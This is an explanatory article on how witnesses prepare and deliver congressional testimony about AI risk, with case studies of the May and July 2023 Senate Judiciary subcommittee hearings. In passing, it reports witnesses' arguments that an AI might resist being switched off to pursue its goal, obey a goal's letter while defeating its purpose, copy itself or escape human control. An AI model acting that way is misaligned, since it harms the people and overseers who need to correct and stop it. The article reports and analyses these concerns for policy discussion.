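# Congressional testimony on AI risk: how witnesses write and deliver it, and how it is received

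## How testimony is prepared, delivered and recorded

Congressional testimony is evidence that a person gives to a committee of the United States Congress, usually to help its members write a law, oversee the government or investigate a problem. The witness sends the committee a written statement before the hearing, which can be very long, then gives an oral statement at the hearing, usually for about five minutes. Members then ask questions, and the committee can publish everything as the hearing record.

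Artificial intelligence became a regular subject of congressional hearings in 2023. Witnesses have warned of harms ranging from fraud and election interference to biological weapons and systems that escape human control. Some of the best-known testimony came before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, which heard Gary Marcus, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Helen Toner and William Saunders between May 2023 and September 2024. Each had a few minutes to explain firm views on a technical subject to people who mostly had no technical training. Witnesses on AI go through much the same procedure as witnesses on other subjects.

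### Who testifies, and why

Witnesses can testify only by invitation. According to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a series of short guides from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first. The chair, the senior member of the majority party, then sends a formal letter stating the hearing's purpose, date and place, and sometimes a limit on speaking time. The minority party, led on the committee by its ranking member, has the right under Senate Rule XXVI to call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings. Senators seldom invoke this right formally because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. A committee can subpoena someone who declines, but most people are glad to testify.

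Committees generally try to hear a range of views, though no rule requires them to. Chad English, who spent years preparing scientists for Washington at the science communication group COMPASS, told researchers in *Two Myths and One Truth about Congressional Testimony* (2014) that they are invited because they "serve a political purpose for someone". He added that this was no reason to refuse.

The best evidence on how committees choose witnesses comes from *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You. The paper covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018, and sorts the witnesses by affiliation into 18 types. Federal officials made up about 25 percent, corporations 9 percent, and think tanks and universities 8 percent. In regressions on House hearings about legislation, committees drew more heavily on officials, researchers and corporations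 when no bill was attached, and on unions, trade associations and membership groups when there was one. The paper proposes that a chair who has not yet committed to a text still wants to learn about the subject, while a chair with a bill wants to know who will back it.

Party control also affects who testifies. When the president's party did not hold the House, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rose by two points, about a fifth of its usual level. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) attributes such patterns to the tension between members' responsiveness to political pressure and their need to write laws that solve real problems.

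In 1995 the House's new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house agency that had advised committees on emerging technologies. Ban and colleagues compared its two heaviest users, Energy and Commerce and Science, with the other House committees before and after the closure. They found that the share of research witnesses at the two committees fell by at least 24 percent. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two committees and Congress cut committee staff at the same time. Still, it is plausible that losing the agency contributed to the fall, because committees need some expertise of their own to find good experts.

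The same authors counted words associated with analysis in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, which gives a crude measure of what Congress learns from witnesses. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and individual citizens and religious groups used the lowest. In an average testimony of 1,923 words, officials used about 32 more of them than citizens did. Because the measure only picks up vocabulary, a confident but mistaken forecast about AI would score well.

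### The written statement

The *Standing Rules of the Senate* require witnesses before every committee except Appropriations to file a written statement at least one day before the hearing, unless the chair and ranking member agree to waive the requirement. The Congressional Research Service reports that committees also set their own deadlines, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead, but seldom limit the statement's length.

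Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* for the 2025–2026 Congress, a witness who first hears of a hearing from its announcement may have six days to write a statement. The committee must normally announce a hearing seven days ahead, and witnesses must file a statement and a curriculum vitae 24 hours before it starts, or 48 hours before if the committee gave two weeks' notice. If the statement is late, the chair can allow the testimony, refuse it, or let the witness answer questions without giving an opening statement.

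Committee staff read the written statements most closely. They prepare briefing books for senators, which the Congressional Research Service notes may include copies or summaries of the statements along with suggested questions. A senator can therefore ask about a point that the witness made only in writing. English observed that staff go back to old testimony for months or years while they draft laws.

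The House asks for more paperwork. Its rules require nongovernmental witnesses to disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject. Witnesses must also disclose whether they are a director, officer or adviser of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The committee must publish these disclosures no later than a day after the witness appears. For example, in March 2026 Haiman Wong, a fellow in cybersecurity and emerging threats at the R Street Institute, a think tank, completed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2026) six days before a budget hearing of the House Appropriations subcommittee that funds Congress itself. Wong attached a statement and a curriculum vitae and answered "none" on grants, foreign payments and outside positions.

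Compliance looks patchy. The online magazine Responsible Statecraft found that 89 percent of think-tank witnesses before the House Foreign Affairs Committee between 2021 and 2024 worked for organisations that took foreign government money, and that over half of these witnesses disclosed none. Some omissions may be legitimate, because the rule covers only money related to the hearing's subject. The Senate Judiciary Committee asks witnesses for a curriculum vitae but has no equivalent disclosure rule, so a senator who wants to know who pays an AI witness has to ask.

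The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) warned a witness to remove any hidden text or tracked changes not meant for the public before sending the final version of their testimony.

### In the hearing room, and afterwards

The chair and often other members make opening remarks, and the chair introduces the witnesses. Any senator may administer an oath, but according to the Congressional Research Service, most committees rarely use one at hearings on legislation and reserve it for investigations and confirmations. A witness who lies under oath can be charged with perjury. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is also a crime for any witness, sworn or not, to knowingly give a committee false information on a material point or conceal material information. This warning appears above the signature line on the House form.

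When several witnesses testify on a panel, all of them normally speak before the questions start. Each senator then gets a turn to ask questions. Some committees alternate between the parties by seniority, and others go by order of arrival. Many limit each turn to five minutes. The witness's answer counts against the senator's time, which is why members interrupt.

English estimated that at most hearings a witness would be lucky to face six representatives or three senators at once, some of them looking at their phones. Some of the questions are not meant to get information. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper by Ban, Park and You, scored members' questions in transcripts from 1997 to 2018 for grandstanding and for analytical engagement. Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, especially researchers from think tanks and on polarised issues.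 Republicans did so more than Democrats, and engaged less analytically, especially with university scholars. Members whose constituents had less education also grandstanded more.

Members who run out of time or miss the hearing can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing. These answers can be longer and better checked than spoken ones. The Senate requires committees to post a transcript or recording of an open hearing within 21 business days. Most committees also publish a hearing record, which can include the transcript, the written statements, the answers to questions for the record, and letters from people who did not testify. Anyone can then compare a witness's written statement with their spoken testimony.

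Witnesses have limited ways to correct their testimony after a hearing. The U.S. Army Training and Doctrine Command's *So, You've Been Asked to Testify Before Congress* (2003), a handbook that civilians also use, explains that some committees let witnesses correct the grammar in their transcript but not change their answers. To correct the substance of an answer, the witness writes to the chair and asks the committee to print the letter.

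### Getting ready

The published guides list tasks and leave the dates to the witness. With three weeks' notice, the work could fall out like this:

| When | What the witness does |
|---|---|
| Three weeks before | Asks committee staff why they are holding the hearing and what members want to know. Settles on a main claim and on the requests to Congress. |
| Two weeks before | Writes the full statement. Gives it to a specialist and to someone outside the field. |
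| One week before | Finishes the statement. Writes the oral version as a separate text and times it aloud. Studies the members. |
| Last three days | Files the statement and curriculum vitae. Holds a mock hearing. Reads the other witnesses' statements and the news. |
| Afterwards | Checks the transcript. Answers questions for the record. |

With one week's notice, the work in the first three rows has to fit into six days, and the outside reader is probably the first thing to be dropped. But Juan Torres, an engineer who testified twice on the power grid, recommends having one in *A Scientist's Guide to Testifying before Congress*, published by SPIE, an optics and photonics society. Torres also swapped statements with fellow witnesses to avoid repetition, and kept up with events. The questions at one hearing covered an attack on the grid from a month earlier.

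The Army's handbook covers rehearsal most thoroughly. It prescribes a "murder board", a mock hearing in which colleagues play the members and ask hostile questions, and a study book with the members' faces, concerns and earlier exchanges. It also calls for a third, one-minute version of the statement in case the chair is in a hurry. It advises witnesses to print the text on the top half of each page, so that their eyes stay up, and to leave the pages unstapled.

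Charles Blahous, a former public trustee of Social Security and Medicare who has testified many times, suggests asking staff of both parties what their members are likely to raise. In *The Dirty Dozen*, he writes that it is quite possible to get through a whole hearing without being asked a question one has not prepared for. When a witness does get such a question, the University of Michigan's *Testimony/Witness Preparation for U.S. Congressional Hearings* (2022) recommends saying which part one cannot answer, then answering the rest.

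### Cutting ten pages to five minutes

A speaker gets through about 150 words a minute, so a five-minute oral statement holds about 750 words. *Testimony 101* (2022), from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), gives that figure and recommends a written statement of four to six pages, and no more than ten. Ten single-spaced pages come to roughly 5,000 words, which would take 33 minutes to read aloud, so the oral statement can include about 15 percent of a written statement that long.

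In practice, the spoken statement should be shorter than 750 words. Blahous aims to finish in four and a half minutes, which allows 675 words at 150 words a minute, and reports that a text meant for five minutes takes seven or eight in the first rehearsals. If such a text has 750 words, the actual pace is closer to 100 words a minute, so a word count is only a starting estimate and the statement should also be timed aloud.

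Suppose the ten pages argue that AI developers cannot yet tell, before they release a model, whether it would help someone make a weapon. A workable division of the 675 words is this:

- **Greeting and credentials:** 50 words, or 20 seconds.
- **The claim:** 75 words, or 30 seconds, in terms a member could repeat to a reporter.
- **The evidence:** 300 words, or two minutes, on one test. Who ran it, what the model did, and what its developer had expected.
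- **Three requests:** 70 words each, or 84 seconds in all. Each names an actor and an action, for example that Congress should require outside testing before release, oblige developers to report serious incidents, and pay a federal agency to write the tests.
- **Close:** 40 words, or 16 seconds.

The literature review, the second and third examples, the methods and the history of the field stay in the written statement, which the witness asks the chair to enter into the record. The oral statement has to keep a qualification if the claim would mislead without it. If the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, for example, the witness needs to say so, even if that means losing a good line.

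Blahous and the Army both recommend three main points, and Blahous gives each about 100 seconds, or roughly 250 words. That suits a familiar subject such as pension finance, but it is very little for a risk that members have never encountered. In that case, one claim with proper evidence will probably do more than three warnings. Members have complained about witnesses who try to cover too much. Wells's *Working with Congress*, which includes a collection of members' advice to scientists, quotes Representative Robert Walker on witnesses who treat every item as the most important. In the same collection, Senator John Glenn warns against spending five minutes of a ten-minute slot on the first of five points.

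### Where the guides disagree

One minor disagreement is over whether witnesses should read the oral statement aloud. IHPI says that reading it is fine, English wants witnesses to speak from talking points, and Blahous recommends rehearsing a full text until it sounds like conversation. A nervous witness with a dense subject is probably safer with the full text.

Blahous says a written statement should contain only what the witness had mastered and verified before accepting the invitation, which rules out new research. But in the Army's handbook, a committee staffer asks for "original analysis". The two are compatible if the analysis is a new argument from established facts. Where they conflict, Blahous has the better case, because a statement written in six days goes into a permanent public record without peer review.

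Advice to witnesses differs most on whether they should offer opinions. Blahous holds that witnesses are there to inform and should give a view only when a member asks for one, but English warns scientists that Congress will expect concrete recommendations whether or not they feel comfortable making them. Blahous's rule is close to unworkable for AI risk, because the hearings are largely about systems that do not exist yet, and any statement about those involves judgement.

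Senator Pete Domenici's request, also in Wells, suits testimony on AI risk better. He wanted witnesses to state clearly which of their points were opinion, which were theory and which were widely accepted fact. A replicated test result is close to accepted fact, and an explanation of why the model behaved that way is theory. A predicted date for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely AI that matches human ability across most tasks) is opinion, however eminent the witness. Adding a label such as "in my judgment" takes about a second of speaking time.

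## Gary Marcus, May 2023: a statement changed for the room

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, had argued for years that the neural networks behind chatbots are unreliable. On May 16, 2023, he testified beside Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member.

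Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a short speech in what sounded like his own voice. AI software trained on his Senate speeches had cloned the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He then swore in the witnesses, which he said was the Judiciary Committee's custom.

### The written text and the spoken one

Marcus's written statement opened with a similar trick, a fake news story written by GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The story was about leaked documents suggesting that extraterrestrials secretly manipulate the Senate. Marcus did not read it out, but the trade publication CMSWire reported that he began his testimony with it. The same article credits Altman with a story about a dyslexic pool installer that he also left out of his spoken opening, so the reporter was probably working from the written statements.

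In the official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus's written statement and its appendix take up seven pages, compared with 13 for Altman's. Marcus's spoken opening has about 860 words and would take nearly six minutes, so he exceeded the usual time even without the passage about aliens. He does not explain the cut in his later accounts of the day, in his newsletter and podcast. Lack of time is enough to explain it, and Blumenthal had already made the same point with his recording.

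Marcus also added lines to the spoken version, including "Democracy itself is threatened" and a warning that criminals will use AI to create "counterfeit people".

When he spoke, Marcus also left out a more important remark from his written testimony, that OpenAI had not, to his knowledge, submitted to independent audits. Minutes earlier, Altman had told the subcommittee under oath that OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits" before releasing any new system. The two men may have meant different things by an audit, since experts whom a company invites to test its model are not necessarily free to publish what they find. When Marcus called for scientists to examine products before release, he added that he was glad "Sam mentioned that". Anyone who heard him without reading his written testimony would have thought that the two agreed.

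Marcus seems to have changed his text before the hearing began, rather than in response to what he had just heard. *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech* (2023), the version of his statement that TIME magazine printed, includes the new lines and omits both the aliens and the audits, but it lacks the aside about Altman. It also has "LLM" where Marcus said "large language model" in the room. These differences suggest that TIME printed a script he had already finished, although an editor could have removed the aside afterwards.

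Marcus spent about 380 words on harms, including election manipulation, a chatbot's false accusation of sexual harassment against a law professor, and a suicide in which a chatbot seemed to have played a role. He spent 46 words on his two specific proposals. One was to give independent scientists access to AI systems before wide release, as part of a safety evaluation like a clinical trial. The other was to create an international body for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The senators had to draw out the rest of his policy ideas.

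### What the senators took up

Blumenthal opened the seven-minute question rounds by repeating Marcus's phrase "perfect storm". Marcus had also compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, and Blumenthal suggested that a bomb might be a better comparison. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said that the witnesses had described the dangers in terms "which are hard to forget", and quoted Marcus on the threat to democracy, one of the lines Marcus had added for the spoken version.

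The CERN comparison worked less well. Durbin called CERN an "international arbiter of nuclear research", which made it sound like a regulator, and asked which existing US agency could respond to the dangers. Marcus answered that several could help but that the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation. He argued that there were too many risks, and that the technology was moving too fast, for agencies that each gave AI only part of their attention. He had not mentioned a national agency in his opening statement.

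Durbin then asked how an international body could get authority over companies everywhere. Marcus said this was probably above his pay grade, but that companies might welcome common rules because retraining a model for each country would cost so much. Altman asked to speak and supported him, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent. In *Two models of AI oversight*, Marcus recalls that Altman had told him before the hearing that he liked the idea. Marcus replied that Altman should tell the Senate, but never expected him to do it.

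Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI developers. Altman and Marcus agreed that there should be an agency. Montgomery disagreed, arguing that existing regulators could act sooner on present risks. When Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, she conceded the point. Senator Mazie Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for such a versatile tool. Altman told her he had in mind future systems approaching AGI, and that the models available then did not need a licensing agency.

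Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. He also wanted a nimble agency with the power to recall products, and public funding for research on making AI safer. Kennedy liked the clarity of the first idea but was not sure he agreed with it. "You didn't ask for three that you would agree with," Marcus replied. In a minute or two, the exchange gave the subcommittee clearer proposals than Marcus's opening statement had.

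Marcus also used the appendix to his written statement when answering questions. Hawley had brought a research paper on predicting public opinion with language models and asked what such models might do to elections. Marcus referred him to two items in the appendix, a *Wall Street Journal* article about chatbots altering people's political beliefs and a study with a similar finding. He described the study as "not yet published, not yet peer reviewed", a brief caveat that helped Hawley judge how far to trust it. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked about local news, Marcus cited a count of about 50 websites that bots were already generating, apologised that it was not in the appendix, and promised to send it to her office.

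The best-known exchange began when Blumenthal misread an old remark of Altman's. He quoted Altman as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. He asked Altman for his biggest nightmare, and Altman talked about employment. When Marcus's turn came, he said he didn't know if he was allowed to do this, but he doubted that employment was Altman's worst fear, and Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal let Altman respond, and Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

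In *The Race to Control AI*, an episode of his podcast with Aventine, Marcus explains that he stepped in because he thought Altman had not really answered. Even Altman's second answer was vague. He did not mention extinction, although Blumenthal had just read out Altman's own words on the subject.

### The written answers

Durbin, Blumenthal and Kennedy also sent Marcus questions for the record. He replied on June 13 with the five-page *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), which includes the same list of eight recommendations twice, almost word for word. He called for a national agency, work towards a global one, FDA-style approval for large deployments and audits afterwards. He also wanted more transparency about training data, access for independent scientists, research on AI that can reason about human values, and the "licensing and watermarking" of AI systems.

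Marcus and Altman meant somewhat different things by licensing. For Altman, a licence was permission to develop a model above a certain level of capability. Marcus wrote that licences and watermarks would let people trace harm back to the company responsible. The part of Marcus's plan closest to Altman's was the FDA-style review. A company would submit a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough, and outside experts could demand more data. Small research deployments would need little more than registration.

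Marcus's advice on copyright went further than anything in his opening statement. He proposed requiring companies to get creators' consent and pay for a licence to train on copyrighted work. After a transition of perhaps three years, systems that could not identify and compensate their sources would lose legal access to copyrighted material. Generative AI could not do this in 2023, so companies would have had to invent new methods or do without the material.

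Marcus was frank about the limits of his knowledge. Asked about teenagers' safety, he wrote that he saw no immediate way to guarantee it with chatbots, except by restricting access by age. He said he was no expert on how to organise a regulator, and suggested the FDA's organisation chart as a starting point.

### How people received it

Much of the coverage was about agreement. The Brookings commentary *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) emphasized that senators of both parties and industry witnesses wanted tougher disclosure rules. It also argued for a new agency, saying that separate rules for finance, health and other sectors would be disjointed. Gizmodo's headline, *An AI Skeptic Agreed With Altman*, focused on the two men's shared support for an agency. Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023) presented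 Marcus as an expert who warned that the nation's fate might depend on tough rules.

Most of the attention still went to Altman. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* reported that he had spoken at a private dinner for about 60 lawmakers the night before, and concluded that he "had won the day". Will Oremus of *The Washington Post*, interviewed in On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, called the result "a hero pose" for the man building the technology. Oremus credited Marcus with pressing for transparency about training data, a demand he said Altman sidestepped. He also noted that the subcommittee had not invited the former Google researchers who were among the first to warn publicly about large language models.

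Oremus's other complaint, that the hearing dwelt on speculative harms at the expense of present ones, is harder to accept. *Brief notes on the Senate hearing on AI oversight*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about catastrophic risk, found that the hearing mostly covered near-term problems such as jobs, bias and elections. The transcript supports this. Senators asked about song rights, polling places, local newspapers and languages other than English, and only occasionally about AI that might kill people.

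Marcus told TechCrunch that week that he was "profoundly moved" to be there, though he regretted that the hearing had not covered enforcement, national security or autonomous weapons. A few weeks later he called the hearing, in many ways, the highlight of his career. But he already feared regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to protect themselves. At the time, he thought Altman was at least partly sincere.

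By the second anniversary, Marcus had changed his mind about Altman's support for regulation. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) wrote that he had believed it at the time "but I probably shouldn't have". He pointed out that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for rules. He also challenged Altman's sworn answer to Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI. According to Marcus, Altman had an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, and had not mentioned that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

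### The agency, the licence and the 50 years

The proposals got no further than a framework for an AI law, which Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023. It included licensing, an independent oversight body, transparency rules and liability. In a 2024 interview, *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024), Marcus still called an agency the best thing Congress could do, but he did not think Congress would create one soon. He compared going without one to having senators pore over the trial data for each new drug. In May 2025 he wrote that there was still no national AI agency, that Congress had passed no meaningful AI regulation, and that it was now trying to stop the states from passing their own.

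Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. Fortune (2025) reported that he now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* reported his warning that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. Two years earlier, a licensing agency had been the first of the three reforms he proposed to Kennedy.

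Altman could point out that in 2023 he wanted licences only for models more powerful than those of the day. But OpenAI's models had become more capable since then, so by his own argument the case for a licence was stronger. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood in Washington. That would explain both appearances, and it is a reason to give little weight to a chief executive's request for regulation until there is a bill to support or oppose.

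Marcus's own remark most open to criticism was about AGI. Discussing jobs, he told Blumenthal, "maybe let's say it's 50 years". This was looser than the estimate the LessWrong post took it to be, because he had just said that nobody knew whether AI would take over human work in 10 years or 100. He did say plainly that AGI was not close, and that in 20 years people would laugh at how unreliable AI had been in 2023 and how poorly it had planned and reasoned.

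Much of that change took less than four years. In October 2026 OpenAI released manuscripts, all written by a single model, that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. Even comparatively cautious forecasters now have timelines much shorter than 50 years. In a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. Marcus's complaint about unreliability has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested AI models on questions that are easy for people. The best five got at least 96 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, including on close variants.

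Marcus was still sceptical in September 2024, when he told Hendrix that Elon Musk's forecast of AGI by the end of 2025 was a "crazy idea" and that he had offered Musk a million-dollar bet against it. Musk did not reply. Marcus would probably have won, since researchers were still arguing in late 2026 about when AI would match the best human experts. But he also said in the interview that no system since GPT-4 had significantly improved on its reasoning, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

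## Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, July 2023: three ways to shorten a long statement

On July 25, 2023, ten weeks after Marcus testified, the subcommittee heard three witnesses who had signed a public statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dario Amodei was chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had co-written a popular AI textbook and studied how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

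Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called these unenforceable and said he wanted to use the hearing "to write real laws".

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record, Amodei's written statement takes up six pages, Bengio's 14 and Russell's 21. Yet Amodei's oral statement was the longest, at about 830 words, compared with about 615 for Bengio's and 685 for Russell's.

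### What each witness kept

Amodei shortened his statement by limiting the subjects he discussed. He divided the risks of AI into short-term ones that already existed, such as bias and misinformation; medium-term ones two to three years away; and long-term ones from autonomous systems that might threaten humanity. He named all three groups in one sentence, then spoke only about the medium-term risk that people would misuse biology.

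Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts how AI could help people make biological weapons. Amodei said that making one involved some steps that nobody could learn from Google or textbooks, and that the AI of 2023 could fill in some of these, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in "2 to 3 years", he saw a substantial risk that AI would fill in all of them. He then asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to stored models, to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and to fund work on improving the tests.

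Most of this came almost word for word from his written statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023). But when he spoke, he left out the forecast's condition, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", which made the forecast sound firmer. He also left out an admission that strict testing might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. It would have taken about ten seconds to say, and few chief executives volunteer this about their own industry.

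In his written statement, Amodei also gave the three trends he was extrapolating. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly six to 20 times a year. Blumenthal listed the same three factors in his opening remarks, but Amodei did not mention them in his oral statement. The calculation measures what goes into a model, so it cannot show which steps in making a weapon the model will master. Amodei relied on the biology study for that, and he offered senators its details only in a private briefing.

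Bengio kept his outline and cut the explanations. He named four factors that governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as intended, how intelligent it is, and how much it can do in the world. He then called on governments to regulate AI, with licences and legal liability, to pay for much more safety research, and to develop countermeasures against "rogue AIs", which pursue harmful goals outside human control.

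Bengio left the reasoning that makes a rogue AI plausible out of his spoken testimony. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he explained that an AI system might conclude that it must not be turned off, because then it could not achieve its goal. He also compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract, which the other party can obey to the letter while defeating its purpose. Either point would have helped a listener more than the full list of factors, which no senator mentioned again.

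Some details also changed when Bengio spoke. In writing, he expected human-level AI within "a few years to a couple of decades", but aloud he gave the vaguer "a few years or decades". He also turned Altman's remark in May that AI could go "quite wrong" into "terribly wrong". *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate*, the version on his own website, has yet another opening.

Russell had the most to cut, and he kept his most vivid material. He recalled that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. Ignoring this, Russell said, was as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and received the reply "Humanity is currently out of the office." He backed the subcommittee's existing ideas, including licensing and a national agency, and added four rules:

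- People have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- No algorithm may decide to kill a human being.
- Every system has a kill switch, which must operate if the system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
- Companies must recall systems that break the rules, whether by defaming someone or by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

To shorten *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) cut a history of AI, an account of a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist, and the observation that the rules on sandwiches far outnumber those on AI. The statement didn't need these, but he also cut two serious qualifications. One was that nobody yet knew how to define a rule that would prohibit only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. The other was that his basic safety requirements were necessary but not sufficient, since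 a system could meet them all and still do harm.

Russell drew on his long text again that December for *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), his contribution to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios".

### What the senators took up

Five senators attended, and four asked questions. Blumenthal began with a story that Russell had told only in writing. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy, so it is better to prepare too early than too late. Blumenthal quoted Rutherford but left out Szilard, and turned Russell's warning into encouragement by citing the Manhattan Project and the moon landing as proof that "we know how to do big things".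 He then returned to the aliens' email, which he called "a siren blaring for everyone to hear".

Hawley wanted to know who controlled the technology, and asked how much of Anthropic Google owned. Amodei could not remember exactly but guessed "low double digits". When Hawley cited press reports of a $300 million investment and a stake of at least 10 percent, Amodei said that sounded broadly correct. He could not say why nobody had publicised the deal at the time, and he could not rule out a future link between Claude and Google's search engine. A chief executive should expect such questions, particularly from a senator who has long attacked the largest technology companies.

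Amodei also told Hawley, "We don't train on, you know, publicly available information." That cannot be literally true, because Anthropic trained Claude on text from the public web. He was talking about privacy and probably meant something narrower, but no senator challenged him.

In the second question round, Hawley turned to the first recommendation in Amodei's written statement, securing the supply chain, and asked where most AI chips were made. Amodei named the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC but did not know where some of the later steps took place. When asked whether to restrict Chinese components, he said he did not have "a huge amount of knowledge" and was more concerned about chips and models reaching the wrong hands. When asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production, he said he was not an economist but agreed that Taiwan was a worry.

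Russell was better informed. He described new chip plants in the United States and Germany, and said that an invasion the next day would leave the country "in a huge amount of trouble". Amodei then made his best point, that new plants would take perhaps five to seven years, while he expected the biological danger in two to three. But he had put the supply chain first among his requests, and he would have done better to follow Blahous's advice to write only about what one has mastered.

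Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Russell how to deal with fake political videos when a small label at the end would not be enough. He replied that credit card terms used to run to 14 pages of tiny print, until Congress required companies to display the main ones prominently. Klobuchar told him he couldn't compare a credit card to someone falsely announcing a nuclear explosion. Russell was talking about the size of the label, and on that point the comparison was sound, but it made the harm seem small. He did better with his next suggestion, a big red frame around any machine-generated image.

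Bengio made his boldest claim in answer to a question about countermeasures. He said his "calculations" were that good regulation could make a rogue AI less likely "by maybe a factor of 100". He gave no calculation at the hearing or in his written statement, and nobody asked for one. Without a starting probability, it is hard to tell how much danger would remain, since a factor of 100 could mean a cut from 10 percent to 0.1 percent or from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. He added that regulation would not bring the risk to zero, especially the risk from people who ignore the rules.

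In the same answer, Bengio corrected the chair, Blumenthal, who had said that all three witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps "just a couple of years away". Bengio said it could take a few years or a couple of decades.

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell proposed creating an agency and removing dangerous systems from the market. Bengio wanted spending on safety to match spending on more capable AI. Amodei chose testing, and said he did not mind whether a new or existing agency ran it as long as it happened fast. The witnesses also agreed with Blumenthal that companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do.

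### The reception

IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* led with the biology forecast and presented the hearing as evidence that fears of uncontrollable AI had moved from science fiction into the mainstream. A Canadian report, listed by We Count as *Canadian AI Pioneer Brings Plea to U.S. Congress*, focused on Bengio. Senator Blumenthal's office put election security first in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*.

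As in May, at least one journalist worked from a written text. Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), published that morning, quoted what Bengio "will say in his opening remarks" about classified countermeasures. The quoted sentences are in his written statement, but he did not say them in his opening.

Groups worried about extinction were pleased with the hearing. The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023) commended witnesses and senators for a "substantive discussion of existential risks". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, applauded the subcommittee for consulting leading experts. Its statement, *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’* (Aguirre, 2023), also called for regulation to cover present harms such as discrimination.

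IBJ reported that some researchers rejected the short timelines, and that others pointed out that exaggerating AI's power could help companies sell it. A company might also gain from testing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

The charge of self-interest applies more to Amodei than to Bengio or Russell, who did not run AI companies and had both signed a letter in March asking developers to pause. Amodei, though, had conceded in writing that the rules he wanted might slow his own industry. A warning can also be correct even if it serves a company's commercial interest, so the evidence for it matters more than the motive behind it.

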